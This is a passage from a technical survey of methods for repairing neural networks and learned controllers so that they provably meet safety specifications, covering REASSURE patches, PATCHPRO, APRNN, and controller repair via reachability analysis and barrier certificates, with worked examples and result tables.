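Property 8 covers a five-dimensional region, and the number of linear regions grows quickly with dimension. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an estimate that an n-dimensional polytope meets roughly mⁿ linear regions in a network with m units. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, this gives 90,000 regions in two dimensions and about 2.4 trillion in five, each with many corners. In 2021, tools could compute the linear regions of a network this size only in one or two dimensions.

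Another difficulty is that the property permits either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". A linear program cannot express this choice, because the average of any two of its solutions is also a solution. The option with the lowest score wins, so if every other option scores 0.9, the property holds when "clear of conflict" scores 0 and "weak left" scores 2, or the reverse. But in the average of these two cases, both permitted options score 1, so one of the others wins with 0.9.

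Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the property with a stricter one that required, at each key point, whichever of the two permitted options had scored better in the original network. This can rule out repairs that the original property would allow. The proof also holds only if all the corners of a region require the same option. If one corner requires "weak left" and another "clear of conflict", the network can give a forbidden answer somewhere between them, as in the average above. Splitting regions beforehand along the line where the two scores are equal prevents this.

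Even with a valid proof for all ten planes, the repaired network does not satisfy property 8. In the generalization test, it still violates the property on 290 of the 5,466 counterexamples from other planes. The proof applies only to inputs on the ten planes, and because a plane has no volume in five-dimensional space, an input drawn at random from the full region will almost certainly lie on none of them.

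## Adding patch networks for chosen input regions, from 2021

Changing a weight can alter a network's output far from the fault, and a later repair can undo an earlier one. Decoupling the weights does not prevent either problem, and it can make the network's function discontinuous. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li therefore leave all the existing weights unchanged. Their tool, REASSURE, adds a small second network, called a patch, whose output is zero except in and just around the linear region that contains the fault.

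### Finding the region and the correction

Fu and Li's example has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

The specification requires the output to be between 0 and 2 for every input. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6.

REASSURE first finds the linear region around this faulty input, x̃. Let z be the value that a hidden unit receives at x̃, before the ReLU, and let ∇z be its gradient. If the unit is on at x̃, it stays on while

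z + ∇z·(x − x̃) ≥ 0,

and if it is off, it stays off while the same expression is at most zero. These inequalities, one for each hidden unit, describe the region together with the limits of the input domain. In the example both units are on, so the region A contains the inputs with x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂. There f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1).

Next, REASSURE looks for a correction p(x) = c·x + d, a linear function plus a constant, that solves

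minimise the largest |p(x)| over A, subject to f(x) + p(x) ∈ Y for every x in A,

where Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Since f and p are both linear on A, it is enough to check the corners, and the problem becomes a linear program.

| Corner of A | Original output | With −x₁/2 − x₂/2 | With −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
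| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Fu and Li give −x₁/2 − x₂/2 as the solution. It lowers the maximum from 3 to 2, but it doesn't meet the specification because it pushes the output at (0.2, 0.4) below zero. The correction in the last column meets the specification. Both corrections change the output by at most 1. Any correction that meets the specification must change the output by at least 1 somewhere, because the output at (1, 1) has to fall by 1.

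A region with many inputs can have too many corners to list. Fu and Li avoid listing them by using duality, a standard technique in linear programming. It proves an upper limit on a linear function over a region by adding multiples of the region's inequalities. In the example, the corrected output is two thirds of 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, so it is at most 2 if 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Adding three times the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 to x₂ ≤ 1 proves this without listing any corners. REASSURE treats the multipliers as extra unknowns in the linear program, so the solver finds the correction and its proof together in polynomial time. It can therefore repair a full linear region of an image classifier with 784 inputs, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair only lines and planes.

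### Confining the correction to the region

The correction would do damage if it applied everywhere, so REASSURE multiplies its reach by a support network, which outputs 1 inside the region and falls to zero outside. Write the region as a list of m inequalities, aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. For each of them, two ReLUs compute

g(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz), with z = bᵢ − aᵢ·x.

If the inequality holds, z is at least zero and g is exactly 1. If the inequality fails by 1/γ or more, g is zero, and in between it follows a straight slope. The steepness parameter γ is a positive number that the user chooses. The support network combines all the inequalities:

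S(x) = ReLU(g(b₁ − a₁·x) + … + g(bₘ − aₘ·x) − m + 1).

S is 1 throughout the region and zero wherever any inequality fails by at least 1/γ.

The patch is then

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·S(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·S(x) − K),

where K is an upper bound on |p(x)| over the whole input domain. This formula moves p(x) towards zero by K·(1 − S(x)) and stops when it gets there. Inside the region S is 1, so the patch equals p. Where S is zero, the formula moves p by K, which is at least its full size, so the patch is zero. The repaired network computes f(x) + h(x), which is continuous because it consists only of sums and ReLUs.

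In the example with K = 1 and γ = 10, the patch is −0.25 at the point (0.5, 0.25), on the edge of A, and fades to zero as x₂ falls to about 0.238. The output has no jump, but in this narrow strip it changes about 21 times as fast as x₂, whereas before the repair it changed at the same rate as x₂. A larger γ makes the strip narrower and the slope steeper. The patch would therefore break a global specification that limits how fast the output may change, just as a jump would.

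### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and Li prove four guarantees for ReLU networks when the specification requires outputs to lie in the same flat-sided, convex set throughout a collection of linear regions.

- The repaired network meets the specification (soundness).
- REASSURE always finds a patch (completeness). On a single region this is easy to see, because p can cancel f and put any acceptable output in its place.
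- Among all ReLU networks that are linear on the repaired region and meet the specification there, none has a smaller largest change in output over the input domain (minimality).
- Linear regions that don't touch the repaired region keep exactly their old outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it (locality).

Minimality here refers to the change in the network's outputs, whereas the methods in the previous two sections minimise the change in its weights. The minimality and locality guarantees hold only if γ is large enough. Fu and Li prove that a large enough value exists but leave open how to compute it. When only one region is repaired, the correction inside it is right for any positive γ.

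If two faulty regions share a boundary, separate patches would both act on that boundary and correct it twice. To avoid this, REASSURE puts the regions in order, A₁ to A_L, with corrections p₁ to p_L. It applies p₁ to all of them, then p₂ − p₁ to all except A₁, then p₃ − p₂ to all except A₁ and A₂, and so on. An input that is only in A₃ therefore receives p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₃. The support network for a group of regions is the maximum of their separate support networks.

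Tao and colleagues found cases in which these guarantees fail. One of their examples has three demands in a single linear region, which no decoupled repair can meet. REASSURE cannot meet them either, because a single correction p keeps the outputs on a straight line. REASSURE is therefore incomplete for lists of inputs in general, and its implementation returns a faulty network instead of reporting failure. It can also fail when two neighbouring regions have different requirements, because the output on their shared boundary may violate both. Running the repaired network on the listed inputs would catch the first error, but catching the second requires a verifier.

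### Accurate repairs that do not spread

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled repair, with fine-tuning, and with retraining on the original data plus the faulty inputs.

| Network and repair set | Accuracy before | REASSURE | Decoupled repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 100 images | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 81.9% |
| HCAS, 87 linear regions | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | – | – |
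| AlexNet, 50 photographs | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 82.1% | 66.9% |

All the repairs in the table corrected their whole repair set, except that retraining fixed only 96% of the photographs.

The higher accuracy on digits is not a sign of generalization, because Fu and Li took the 100 faulty images from the same 10,000-image test set they used to measure accuracy. Correcting those images adds exactly one percentage point. Repairing 10, 20 and 50 images raised accuracy by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points, again exactly the share of test images repaired.

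REASSURE also removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier and left its accuracy at 96.8%. Removing them with the smallest possible change to the output weights had reduced accuracy to about 5%.

HCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The specification required "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and the network violated it in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired them in 2.5 seconds, while the decoupled repair took 26 seconds, almost all of it spent listing corners. Fu and Li checked for side effects with the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right, which the network already met in 79 regions. REASSURE caused no violations in these regions, even when it repaired only some of the faulty ones. Decoupled repairs caused violations in up to 8% of them when applied to the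 first layer and up to 66% when applied to the last.

For AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer, whose values are called features, instead of the input. Such a patch still corrects the listed photographs and needs about a thousandth of the parameters. However, it can also affect other photographs with similar features, even ones that look quite different. This may be why accuracy fell by almost two points on AlexNet and hardly at all on the other networks.

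### One patch for every linear region

The size of a patch depends on the number of inequalities that describe the region. In HCAS, Fu and Li needed only about 3 of the 125 inequalities for a typical region, so each patch added 66 parameters. Even so, 87 patches add about 5,700 parameters, nearly twice as many as the original network had.

Image classifiers are much worse. Without discarding inequalities, a patch on a fully connected network adds

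(n₀ + 1)·(n_out + n_hidden) + 1

parameters, where n₀ is the number of inputs, n_out the number of outputs and n_hidden the total number of hidden units. Tao and colleagues work this out for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. It has 89,610 parameters, and each patch adds 164,851. In another test they repaired 500 linear regions of a deeper digit classifier, which grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million. Classifying a single image then took one minute and 8 GB of memory on a graphics processor.

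The patches brought very little benefit for the resources they required. When Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits, REASSURE took between 8 minutes and more than 4 hours, depending on the network. The repairs did not reduce accuracy on clean images, but they also did not improve it on 9,000 other foggy images. A table that stores the 100 images with their correct labels scored the same and took less than a second to build. REASSURE gives a stronger guarantee than the table, because each patch corrects a whole linear region. But in a network with hundreds of inputs and units, the linear region around an image is so small that it rarely contains another image of interest.

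Repairing a larger region requires finding and patching every faulty linear region within it, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the network's depth. When Tao and colleagues gave REASSURE 3,187 flat pieces of the region spanned by some rotated foggy digits, it did not finish in a day.

### One patch for every neighbourhood

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *ADVREPAIR*, drop the link between patches and linear regions. Their tool, which they later renamed PATCHPRO, gives one patch to a whole neighbourhood, however many linear regions it contains. It starts from adversarial images. For each original image xᵢ, the neighbourhood Bᵢ contains every image whose pixels all differ from those of xᵢ by at most r. The repaired network computes

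F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x) for x in Bᵢ,

where N is the original network and Pᵢ is the patch for that neighbourhood. A fixed test, the indicator, compares x with the stored images and switches on the right patch. It takes the place of REASSURE's support network, and it is a plain yes-or-no test, so the output can jump at the edge of a neighbourhood.

PATCHPRO trains each patch much as ART trains a whole network, lowering a loss computed by bound propagation until it reaches zero and splitting regions where it does not. For each wrong label ℓ, the verifier DeepPoly computes a linear function αₗ·x + βₗ that is at least the score of ℓ minus the score of the right label everywhere in the neighbourhood. The loss is the sum of these functions' maximum values over the neighbourhood, with negative maximums counted as zero. Each split halves a neighbourhood along the input dimension that contributes most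 to its loss, and PATCHPRO stops after 25 rounds even if the loss is still above zero.

Most of the patches are single linear layers. For a digit classifier, such a patch has 784 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 7,850 parameters. That is about a twentieth as many as the REASSURE patch has in Tao and colleagues' example.

The table shows a typical result for the larger of two fully connected networks on 200 digits attacked with pixel changes of up to 0.1. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

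| Method | Given attacks corrected | Other attacks on the same images corrected | Images that withstand a new attack | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHPRO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 75 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 2.5% | 0% | 0 points | 6,801 s |
| Decoupled repair | 100% | 49.6% | 0% | 6.1 points | 446 s |
| TRADES | 15.5% | 22.5% | 6.0% | 0.7 points | 23 s |
| ART | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 87.4 points | 639 s |

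PATCHPRO had a 100% success rate and lost no accuracy in all 45 digit experiments, which covered three networks, three values of r and up to 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, the repair took 12 to 21 minutes. REASSURE corrected every attack it was given, but a new attack on the same images always succeeded because REASSURE's linear regions are so small.

Chi and colleagues also repaired property 2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks. A single patch, as large as the original network, covered the whole specified region, and repairs took about 21 seconds on average. The patched networks gave the same advice as the originals on all 5,000 test inputs. ART took 17 seconds and altered 5.2% of the advice. REASSURE altered 85.1%, which is hard to reconcile with its locality theorem unless most of the test inputs were in repaired regions or γ was too small.

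### How much of this the patches achieve

The perfect scores on images are largely due to the indicator. Detecting that an input is in the neighbourhood of xᵢ also determines the required label, so adding a large enough constant to that label's score would meet the specification without any training. Tao and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, which checks whether an input is in a specified region and, if so, overrides the network's answer. Trained patches are more useful for a property like ACAS Xu's, which forbids one answer but doesn't specify which of the others the network should give.

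An unseen image is in none of the stored neighbourhoods, so PATCHPRO selects patches heuristically, adding up all those trained for the label that N predicts. These patches push the output towards the label N already predicts, so accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

This method of choosing patches has a serious weakness under attack. Chi and colleagues report that after the repair, 93.4% of CIFAR-10 test images withstood attacks on VGG19 and 88.3% on ResNet18, exactly the two networks' accuracies on clean images. In the experiment, they used the prediction for each clean image to choose the patches for its whole neighbourhood, including the attacked versions. A deployed system receives only the attacked version, and if N misclassifies it, the system will choose patches that favour the wrong label. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate detector to recognise attacked images and recover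 their labels. The defence of unseen images is then only as reliable as that detector, which the proofs do not cover.

The proofs also do not extend to the larger networks. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, PATCHPRO attaches its patches to the second-to-last layer. Computing sound bounds on the features of a whole neighbourhood would take too long, so PATCHPRO runs attacks on the image and draws a box around the resulting features. An attack whose features fall outside this box may still succeed. In tests, PATCHPRO corrected all of the given attacks on networks as large as ResNet152 without reducing accuracy. Repairing 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images took 54 to 78 minutes.

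Chi and colleagues varied the size and number of patches on the CIFAR-10 networks. Larger patches, with three hidden layers of 200 units, did no better than single linear layers and often did worse. On ResNet18, with 50 images and the smaller of two attack sizes, 60.0% of test images withstood attacks when the patches were larger, compared with 88.3% when they were linear. DeepPoly also verified repairs more often when the patches were small, probably because each hidden layer loosens the bounds.

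A single patch for all the images corrected only 8% to 18% of the attacks, not much better than guessing among ten classes, whereas one small patch per image corrected them all. A shared patch has to favour different labels for different images, which a single linear layer can hardly do. With one patch per image, however, the system grows with every image it repairs. A thousand patches for a digit classifier add 7.85 million parameters, and the indicator also has to store all the images.

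### Patches that make a network forget

*PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses REASSURE's construction to introduce errors instead of repairing them. Data protection law can oblige a company to delete a person's data, and the company may then have to remove the data's influence from a trained network too. PRUNE adds a patch that makes the network give that data a randomly chosen wrong label. The support network and the patch formula are the same as in REASSURE.

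PRUNE groups similar items and computes one correction for the centre of each group, which avoids solving a linear program for every item. It tests the correction on every item in the group, adds a support network for each item where the correction works, and regroups the rest for another round. Li and colleagues used PRUNE to make networks forget between 100 and 500 training items from each of four data sets. Accuracy on the forgotten items fell by about 90 percentage points or more. Test accuracy did not change on handwritten digits but fell by up to 4 points on CIFAR-10. Forgetting 300 digits took 83% as long as training the network from scratch.

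PRUNE can also make a network forget a whole class. It uses bound propagation to enlarge the region around each item, which extends the effect to unseen images. On test images of the forgotten class, accuracy fell from 97% to 17% for digits and from 88% to 9% for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the other classes also fell, by 1 to 6 points across the four data sets.

It is doubtful that this counts as forgetting. A network retrained without the items still classified most of them correctly because it had learned from similar ones, so a wrong answer from the patched network doesn't show that the items' influence is gone. The patch also leaves the original weights in place, so removing it restores the old network.

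### Verifying a patched network

Any later check of a patched network, for instance against a new specification, must also cover the patches. REASSURE's steep slopes are difficult for simple bound propagation. For example, if one inequality of a support network has γ = 10 and z lies between 0 and 0.5, then ReLU(10z + 1) is between 1 and 6 and ReLU(10z) is between 0 and 5. Bounding them separately puts their difference, g, between −4 and 6, although g is exactly 1 throughout. A verifier that keeps both terms as formulas in z cancels the slopes, but it has to split any region that crosses the edge of a patch. Each patch on the small digit classifier has 200 such inequalities, one for each hidden unit.

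With PATCHPRO, checking a single neighbourhood is easy, since the network there is the original plus one small layer. A region that overlaps several neighbourhoods must be split along their boundaries, and each part needs its own proof. If two neighbourhoods overlap, both patches act on the shared inputs, and the separate proofs no longer apply there.

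## Repairing controllers so that the whole system stays safe, from 2022

The repairs described so far concern a network's output for a given input. A controller's output also moves a physical system, and the usual requirement is that the system never enters a dangerous state, such as a collision. This requirement is harder to meet because the faulty output may come several steps before the damage, and because each corrected output leads the system into new states, where the controller may have other faults.

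A cruise-control task from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* shows why preventing immediate collisions isn't enough. The state consists of the gap p to the car in front and the relative speed v, which is negative when the cars are closing. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses a relative acceleration of up to 100 m/s², far more than real brakes can provide. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, full braking takes 40²/(2 × 100) = 8 m. Suppose the gap is 9 m and the controller doesn't brake for one step. The gap shrinks to 5 m. A rule against actions that cause an immediate collision would allow this step because the cars haven't touched, but they will crash about 0.16 seconds later even with full braking.

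The losing set consists of the states from which no actions can prevent a violation. Here it contains every state in which the cars are getting closer and the gap is at most v²/200. If an engineer knows this set, repair becomes an ordinary input-output problem again, since each output only has to keep the next state out of the set. For most systems the set is unknown, and no algorithm can compute it exactly for every system.

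### Two kinds of proof

Reachability analysis computes every state a system can enter from a set of starting states. It passes sets of states, usually boxes, through the controller and the equations of motion one step at a time. For example, if the gap is 9 to 10 m and the relative speed is −40 to −38 m/s, one step of full braking gives a gap of 5.5 to 6.7 m and a speed of −30 to −28 m/s. If no box touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. If all the boxes at one step also lie inside those of the step before, the system is safe forever. The boxes also contain combinations that can't occur, so a box that touches an unsafe state doesn't prove the controller is faulty.

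A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is at most zero at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the next state x′ satisfies B(x′) ≤ λ·B(x), where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If B is at most zero now, the third condition keeps it at most zero at the next step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a car that always brakes fully, one certificate is B = v²/200 − p while the cars are closing and B = −p otherwise, with λ = 1. In the example, B starts at 8 − 9 = −1. Braking keeps it at −1, but one step without braking raises it to 8 − 5 = 3, so checking B one step ahead is enough to detect the faulty action.

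### Retraining on exact unsafe regions

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, applied reachability analysis to the network alone. Their method splits a set of inputs into the network's linear regions. There can be many regions, so it uses rougher bounds to discard those that can't lead to an unsafe output. This made the analysis about five times faster.

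In each remaining region, the method traces unsafe outputs back to exactly the inputs that cause them. In the small network from earlier, if outputs below −0.8 are unsafe for x from 0.5 to 1.5, the unsafe inputs are those above 0.8. The method adds examples from these regions to the training data and retrains until the analysis finds no unsafe inputs and performance is good enough.

Yang and colleagues report that this retraining method repaired every network they tried, for aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing, with negligible loss of performance. The proof covers the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, but not the rocket's path over time. Like other retraining loops, the method may never finish.

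### Keeping the starting states that already succeed

Retraining a controller on its failures can break runs that used to succeed. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) require the repair to preserve these runs. Their tool, ISAR, divides the starting states into small regions and runs a verifier, Verisig, on each. ISAR protects every region that passes. It also simulates 100 runs from each region and tries to repair any region where a run fails.

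ISAR scores a run by its margin. In one test, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe, so the margin is its smallest distance from either limit, and is negative if it crosses one. ISAR makes random changes to the weights and looks for a high value of

average margin in the failing region + λ × average logarithm of the margins in protected regions,

where λ sets how much protection counts. The logarithm falls steeply as a protected run comes close to failing. ISAR sometimes accepts a worse score, to avoid getting stuck, but it rejects any change that makes a sampled protected run fail. At the end, it runs the verifier on every region again.

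The vehicle had 2,000 starting regions and a time limit of 30 seconds. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions. In the second test, a car in a valley has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. ISAR repaired 23.5% of the failing regions in that test. Every region that had passed verification before the repair still passed. The repair percentages are less certain because they include regions where 100 simulated runs succeeded but the verifier could not prove safety.

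Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with STLGym, which fine-tunes a controller by reinforcement learning with the margin as the reward. On the underwater vehicle, STLGym's best result was 81.3%, almost the same as ISAR's. On the mountain car, STLGym's best result was 23.9%, but 89.1% of the previously verified regions no longer passed. Two methods that imitate a planner did worse on the car, though the planner had succeeded from only 2 of the 8,173 failing starts, so they had almost nothing to learn from.

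They also tested a shield, a program that checks each action while the system runs and overrides any it predicts will be unsafe. With the shield, the vehicle failed from 4.9% of the starting states where it had succeeded without it, because the shield's predictions were inaccurate over 30 steps. The shield's computations took 17,687 seconds, compared with 1,560 for ISAR.

ISAR's time excludes verification, which took about 6 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 for the car. One pass over all the regions therefore takes about 200 hours of computing for the vehicle and 490 for the car, although the regions can be verified in parallel. Without its safeguards, ISAR finished in under half a minute but lost 9 verified regions on the vehicle and 29 on the car.

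The final proof covers all starting states in the verified regions for the task's time limit, which is 30 seconds for the vehicle and 110 for the car. It assumes that the equations of motion are exact. A protected region can fail the final check because the search looks only at samples, but none did in these tests.

### Repair constraints from failed verification

Two papers from November 2026 use the proof itself to direct the repair. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, the tool ReachECO repairs controllers built from small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. These controllers round their inputs, which divides the state space into finitely many cells with one action each. ReachECO repairs a controller by choosing new actions for some cells.

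1. ReachECO moves boxes of states forward one step at a time under the current controller.
2. If a box may reach an unsafe state or a known losing state, it searches for another action that avoids this.
3. If it finds none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for actions that stay safe for one step more. If every available action leads to a losing state, it adds the box to the losing set.
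4. It records all the safe sequences it has found as a constraint. A solver then chooses one action per cell so that every constraint holds, preferring actions close to the original ones. If constraints conflict, ReachECO goes back further.
5. It resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

In the cruise-control example, no action works at a gap of 5 m, so ReachECO goes back to 9 m and finds that braking there is safe. Step 4 is necessary because two boxes in the same cell may need different actions, but the cell can have only one.

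The paper proves that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated time. ReachECO always stops if there are finitely many cells, actions and steps, and if the solver finds a solution whenever one exists. If it also tries every action, it finds a repair whenever the reachability analysis can prove one safe. Otherwise it may return "unknown".

ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers in the test, which had caused crashes in 12% to 33% of simulated runs before repair. The safety proof has no time limit and also holds between control steps. It covers about 96% of the states in which the gap between the cars is shrinking, is at most 100 m and leaves enough room to brake. The table compares ReachECO with other methods, some of which repaired a ReLU controller instead.

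| Method | Losing set known | Time | States with a changed output | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, lookup-table controller | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU controller | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | Yes |
| REASSURE, ReLU controller | Yes | 88 s, without verification | 1.2% | Verifier can't handle the patches |
| ReachECO | No | 19 s | 12.6% | Yes |
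| STLGym, ReLU controller | No | 47 s, without verification | 41.4% | No, crashes remained |

Fine-tuning on the lookup-table controller adapts the method of Yang and colleagues. Because the share of changed states counts even tiny changes, it makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. On the ReLU controller, the average change from fine-tuning was 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1, the same as for ReachECO.

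When the losing set was unknown, ReachECO had to look 11 or more steps ahead, which made trying several actions per step too slow. Its developers simplified the search by letting it try only full braking. This works for cruise control because braking is always the safest choice, but other tasks may have no such action.

In a second task, a spacecraft has to dock while keeping below a speed limit that falls as it approaches. ReachECO took 15 to 65 minutes to prove three controllers safe until docking, from any position in a square 50 m wide. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes to 5 cells, and one needed changes to 3,309. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition had proved safety for all of a smaller starting region, even over only 40 steps.

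The third task was to steer a car past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. After that, the car was proven safe until it reached its goal, for every start in a small region around one position. Some of these changes may have been unnecessary, since loose boxes can make verification fail even when the controller is safe.

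All three proofs assume exact equations of motion and correct measurements of the state. The cruise-control proof also assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. The systems have only two to four state variables, and the developers name larger systems as the main open problem.

### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

A proof of safety can also become invalid because the surroundings change. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a controller and a barrier certificate, both neural networks, and add an obstacle that neither was trained for. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and changes nothing outside it. By default, an obstacle spanning 2 to 3 along one axis gets a box spanning 0 to 5.

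Inside the box, the method tries three stages in turn. Stage I keeps an existing controller and changes only the last layer of an existing certificate. It maps the box onto a region that already has a certificate, so the new certificate is

B_new(x) = w·φ(x̃),

where x̃ is the point in the old region that corresponds to x, φ(x̃) lists the values of the certificate's last hidden layer there, and w contains the new weights. All three certificate conditions are linear in w, so a linear program can solve for it, as in the repair of an output layer.

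The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but the linear program checks only a grid. If B_new changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state is within η of a grid point, then requiring B_new ≤ −L·η on the grid ensures that B_new ≤ 0 everywhere. The other two conditions get similar margins. A finer grid needs smaller margins but more points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

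If the linear program has no solution, Stage II adjusts the controller's weights to reduce the total violation and solves for w again after each adjustment. Stage III retrains both networks, but only for the box. A final check uses reachability analysis to find where the system can enter and leave the box. It ensures that the new certificate is at most zero on entry and the old one is at most zero on exit, so neither crossing invalidates the proof.

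Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to four small control problems. They compared local repair with retraining the whole controller and certificate for up to two hours.

| Task | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, each later obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 to 54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28 to 29 s |
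| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 83 to 86 s |

Full retraining failed for every later obstacle. Where retraining succeeded, Lv and colleagues report that local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this average covers only three cases, ranging from 3.5 to 26 times faster. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original's.

Stage I failed for the first obstacle in all four tasks, so the controller itself had to change. Stage I succeeded for nearly all the later obstacles, where the repair could reuse the networks from the previous one. On the mountain car and the pendulum, reusing the original certificate every time made Stages I and II fail for all five obstacles.

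The size of the box also matters. When Lv and colleagues reduced the margin around the obstacle to 60% of the default, all three stages failed in every task. When they increased it to 140%, the mountain car and the pendulum needed retraining inside the box, which took 403 and 863 seconds respectively.

They also compared local repair with a shield over 200 runs. The table gives results with three obstacles. The repair times include all three repairs, and the last column is calculated from the two times.

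| Task | Local repair | Shield | Actions overridden by the shield | Runs after which repair is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 96 s | 573 s | 1,354 | 33 |
| B2 | 115 s | 159 s | 389 | 146 |
| Mountain car | 379 s | 1,010 s | 2,360 | 75 |
| Pendulum | 1,102 s | 1,841 s | 5,789 | 120 |

Local repair succeeded in every run. The shield succeeded in 97% of runs on B1, 99% on B2 and all runs on the other two. A shield is the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears, because it can act immediately, while repair takes up to 15 minutes.

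The proof covers every control step, without a time limit, from all the original starting states, but it doesn't rule out a collision between steps. It assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that the obstacle's position is known and fixed. With several obstacles, it also assumes that the system can't jump from one repaired box to another in a single step. If it can, Lv and colleagues suggest treating the obstacles as one larger obstacle.

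## Changing several layers without changing the architecture, from 2023

In the cruise-control tests, REASSURE repaired the controller, but the verifier could not handle the patches. This is a practical reason to change only a network's weights and biases and keep its architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. Any verifier, software or chip that accepts the original network also accepts the repaired one. The repaired network is also no slower. Tao and colleagues timed a digit classifier on 10,000 images, and it took 0.2 seconds both before and after such a repair, compared with 0.35 seconds after a decoupled repair.

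Retraining also keeps the architecture, but it may never produce a network that a verifier can prove correct. Three later methods are designed to avoid this problem. APRNN and PREPARED replace training with linear programs, and ProRepair trains towards a more precise target.

### APRNN: one linear piece for the whole region

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method splits a specified region into the network's linear regions and lists all their corners. APRNN, a 2023 tool from Tao and colleagues, instead changes the weights until the specified region lies within a single linear region, so it needs only the specified region's corners.

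To achieve this, APRNN requires each hidden unit to be on at all the corners of the region or off at all of them. Any point in the region is a weighted average of the corners, so the value a first-layer unit receives there is the same weighted average of the values it receives at the corners. If those are all at least zero, the average is too, and the unit is on throughout the region. The first layer is then linear on the region, so the same argument applies to the second layer, and so on up to the output. The whole network is therefore linear on the region, and checking the corners is enough.

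These conditions must also be linear in the unknown parameters. APRNN therefore changes the weights of only one layer at a time, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do, together with the biases of that layer and all later ones. Biases are only added, so changing more of them creates no products of unknowns. APRNN decides which units should be on by running the original network on a chosen reference point.

In the small network, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1) and y = b − a. Suppose again that y must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Unit b switches on at x = 1, in the middle of this region. The result depends on the reference point:

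- At x = 1.5 both units are on, so both must be on at 0.5 too. The smallest change raises the bias of b from −1 to −0.5. Unit b then switches on at the edge of the region, and y is −0.5 throughout. The total change is 0.5.
- At x = 0.5 only a is on, so b must be off at 1.5 too. The smallest change lowers the weight of a from 1 to 0.4, lowers the weight of b from 1 to 0.667, and gives the output a bias of −0.2. Then y = −0.4x − 0.2 throughout the region. The total change is 1.133.

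Both networks meet the specification, but neither repair is the smallest possible. The earlier repair that changes the bias of b to −0.8 has size 0.2, but it leaves a bend inside the region, which APRNN does not allow. (These totals count only parameter changes. APRNN's linear program also keeps the outputs at the corners close to their old values.)

APRNN can change a later layer's weights only if all earlier layers are already linear on the region. If they are not, it first works forwards through the network, solving linear programs that make those layers linear without placing any requirement on the output. Each program changes one layer's weights, so the repair may change several layers. In an example from the paper, a region from 1.5 to 3 contains a bend at 2. The first program moves the bend to 3, the edge of the region, and the second changes the output weights to meet the specification.

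### The cost of corners

At every corner, each linear program includes the specification and a constraint for every hidden unit that is changed or comes later in the network. Solving a linear program takes polynomial time, so APRNN's running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of corners. But a box in which d inputs vary has 2ᵈ corners.

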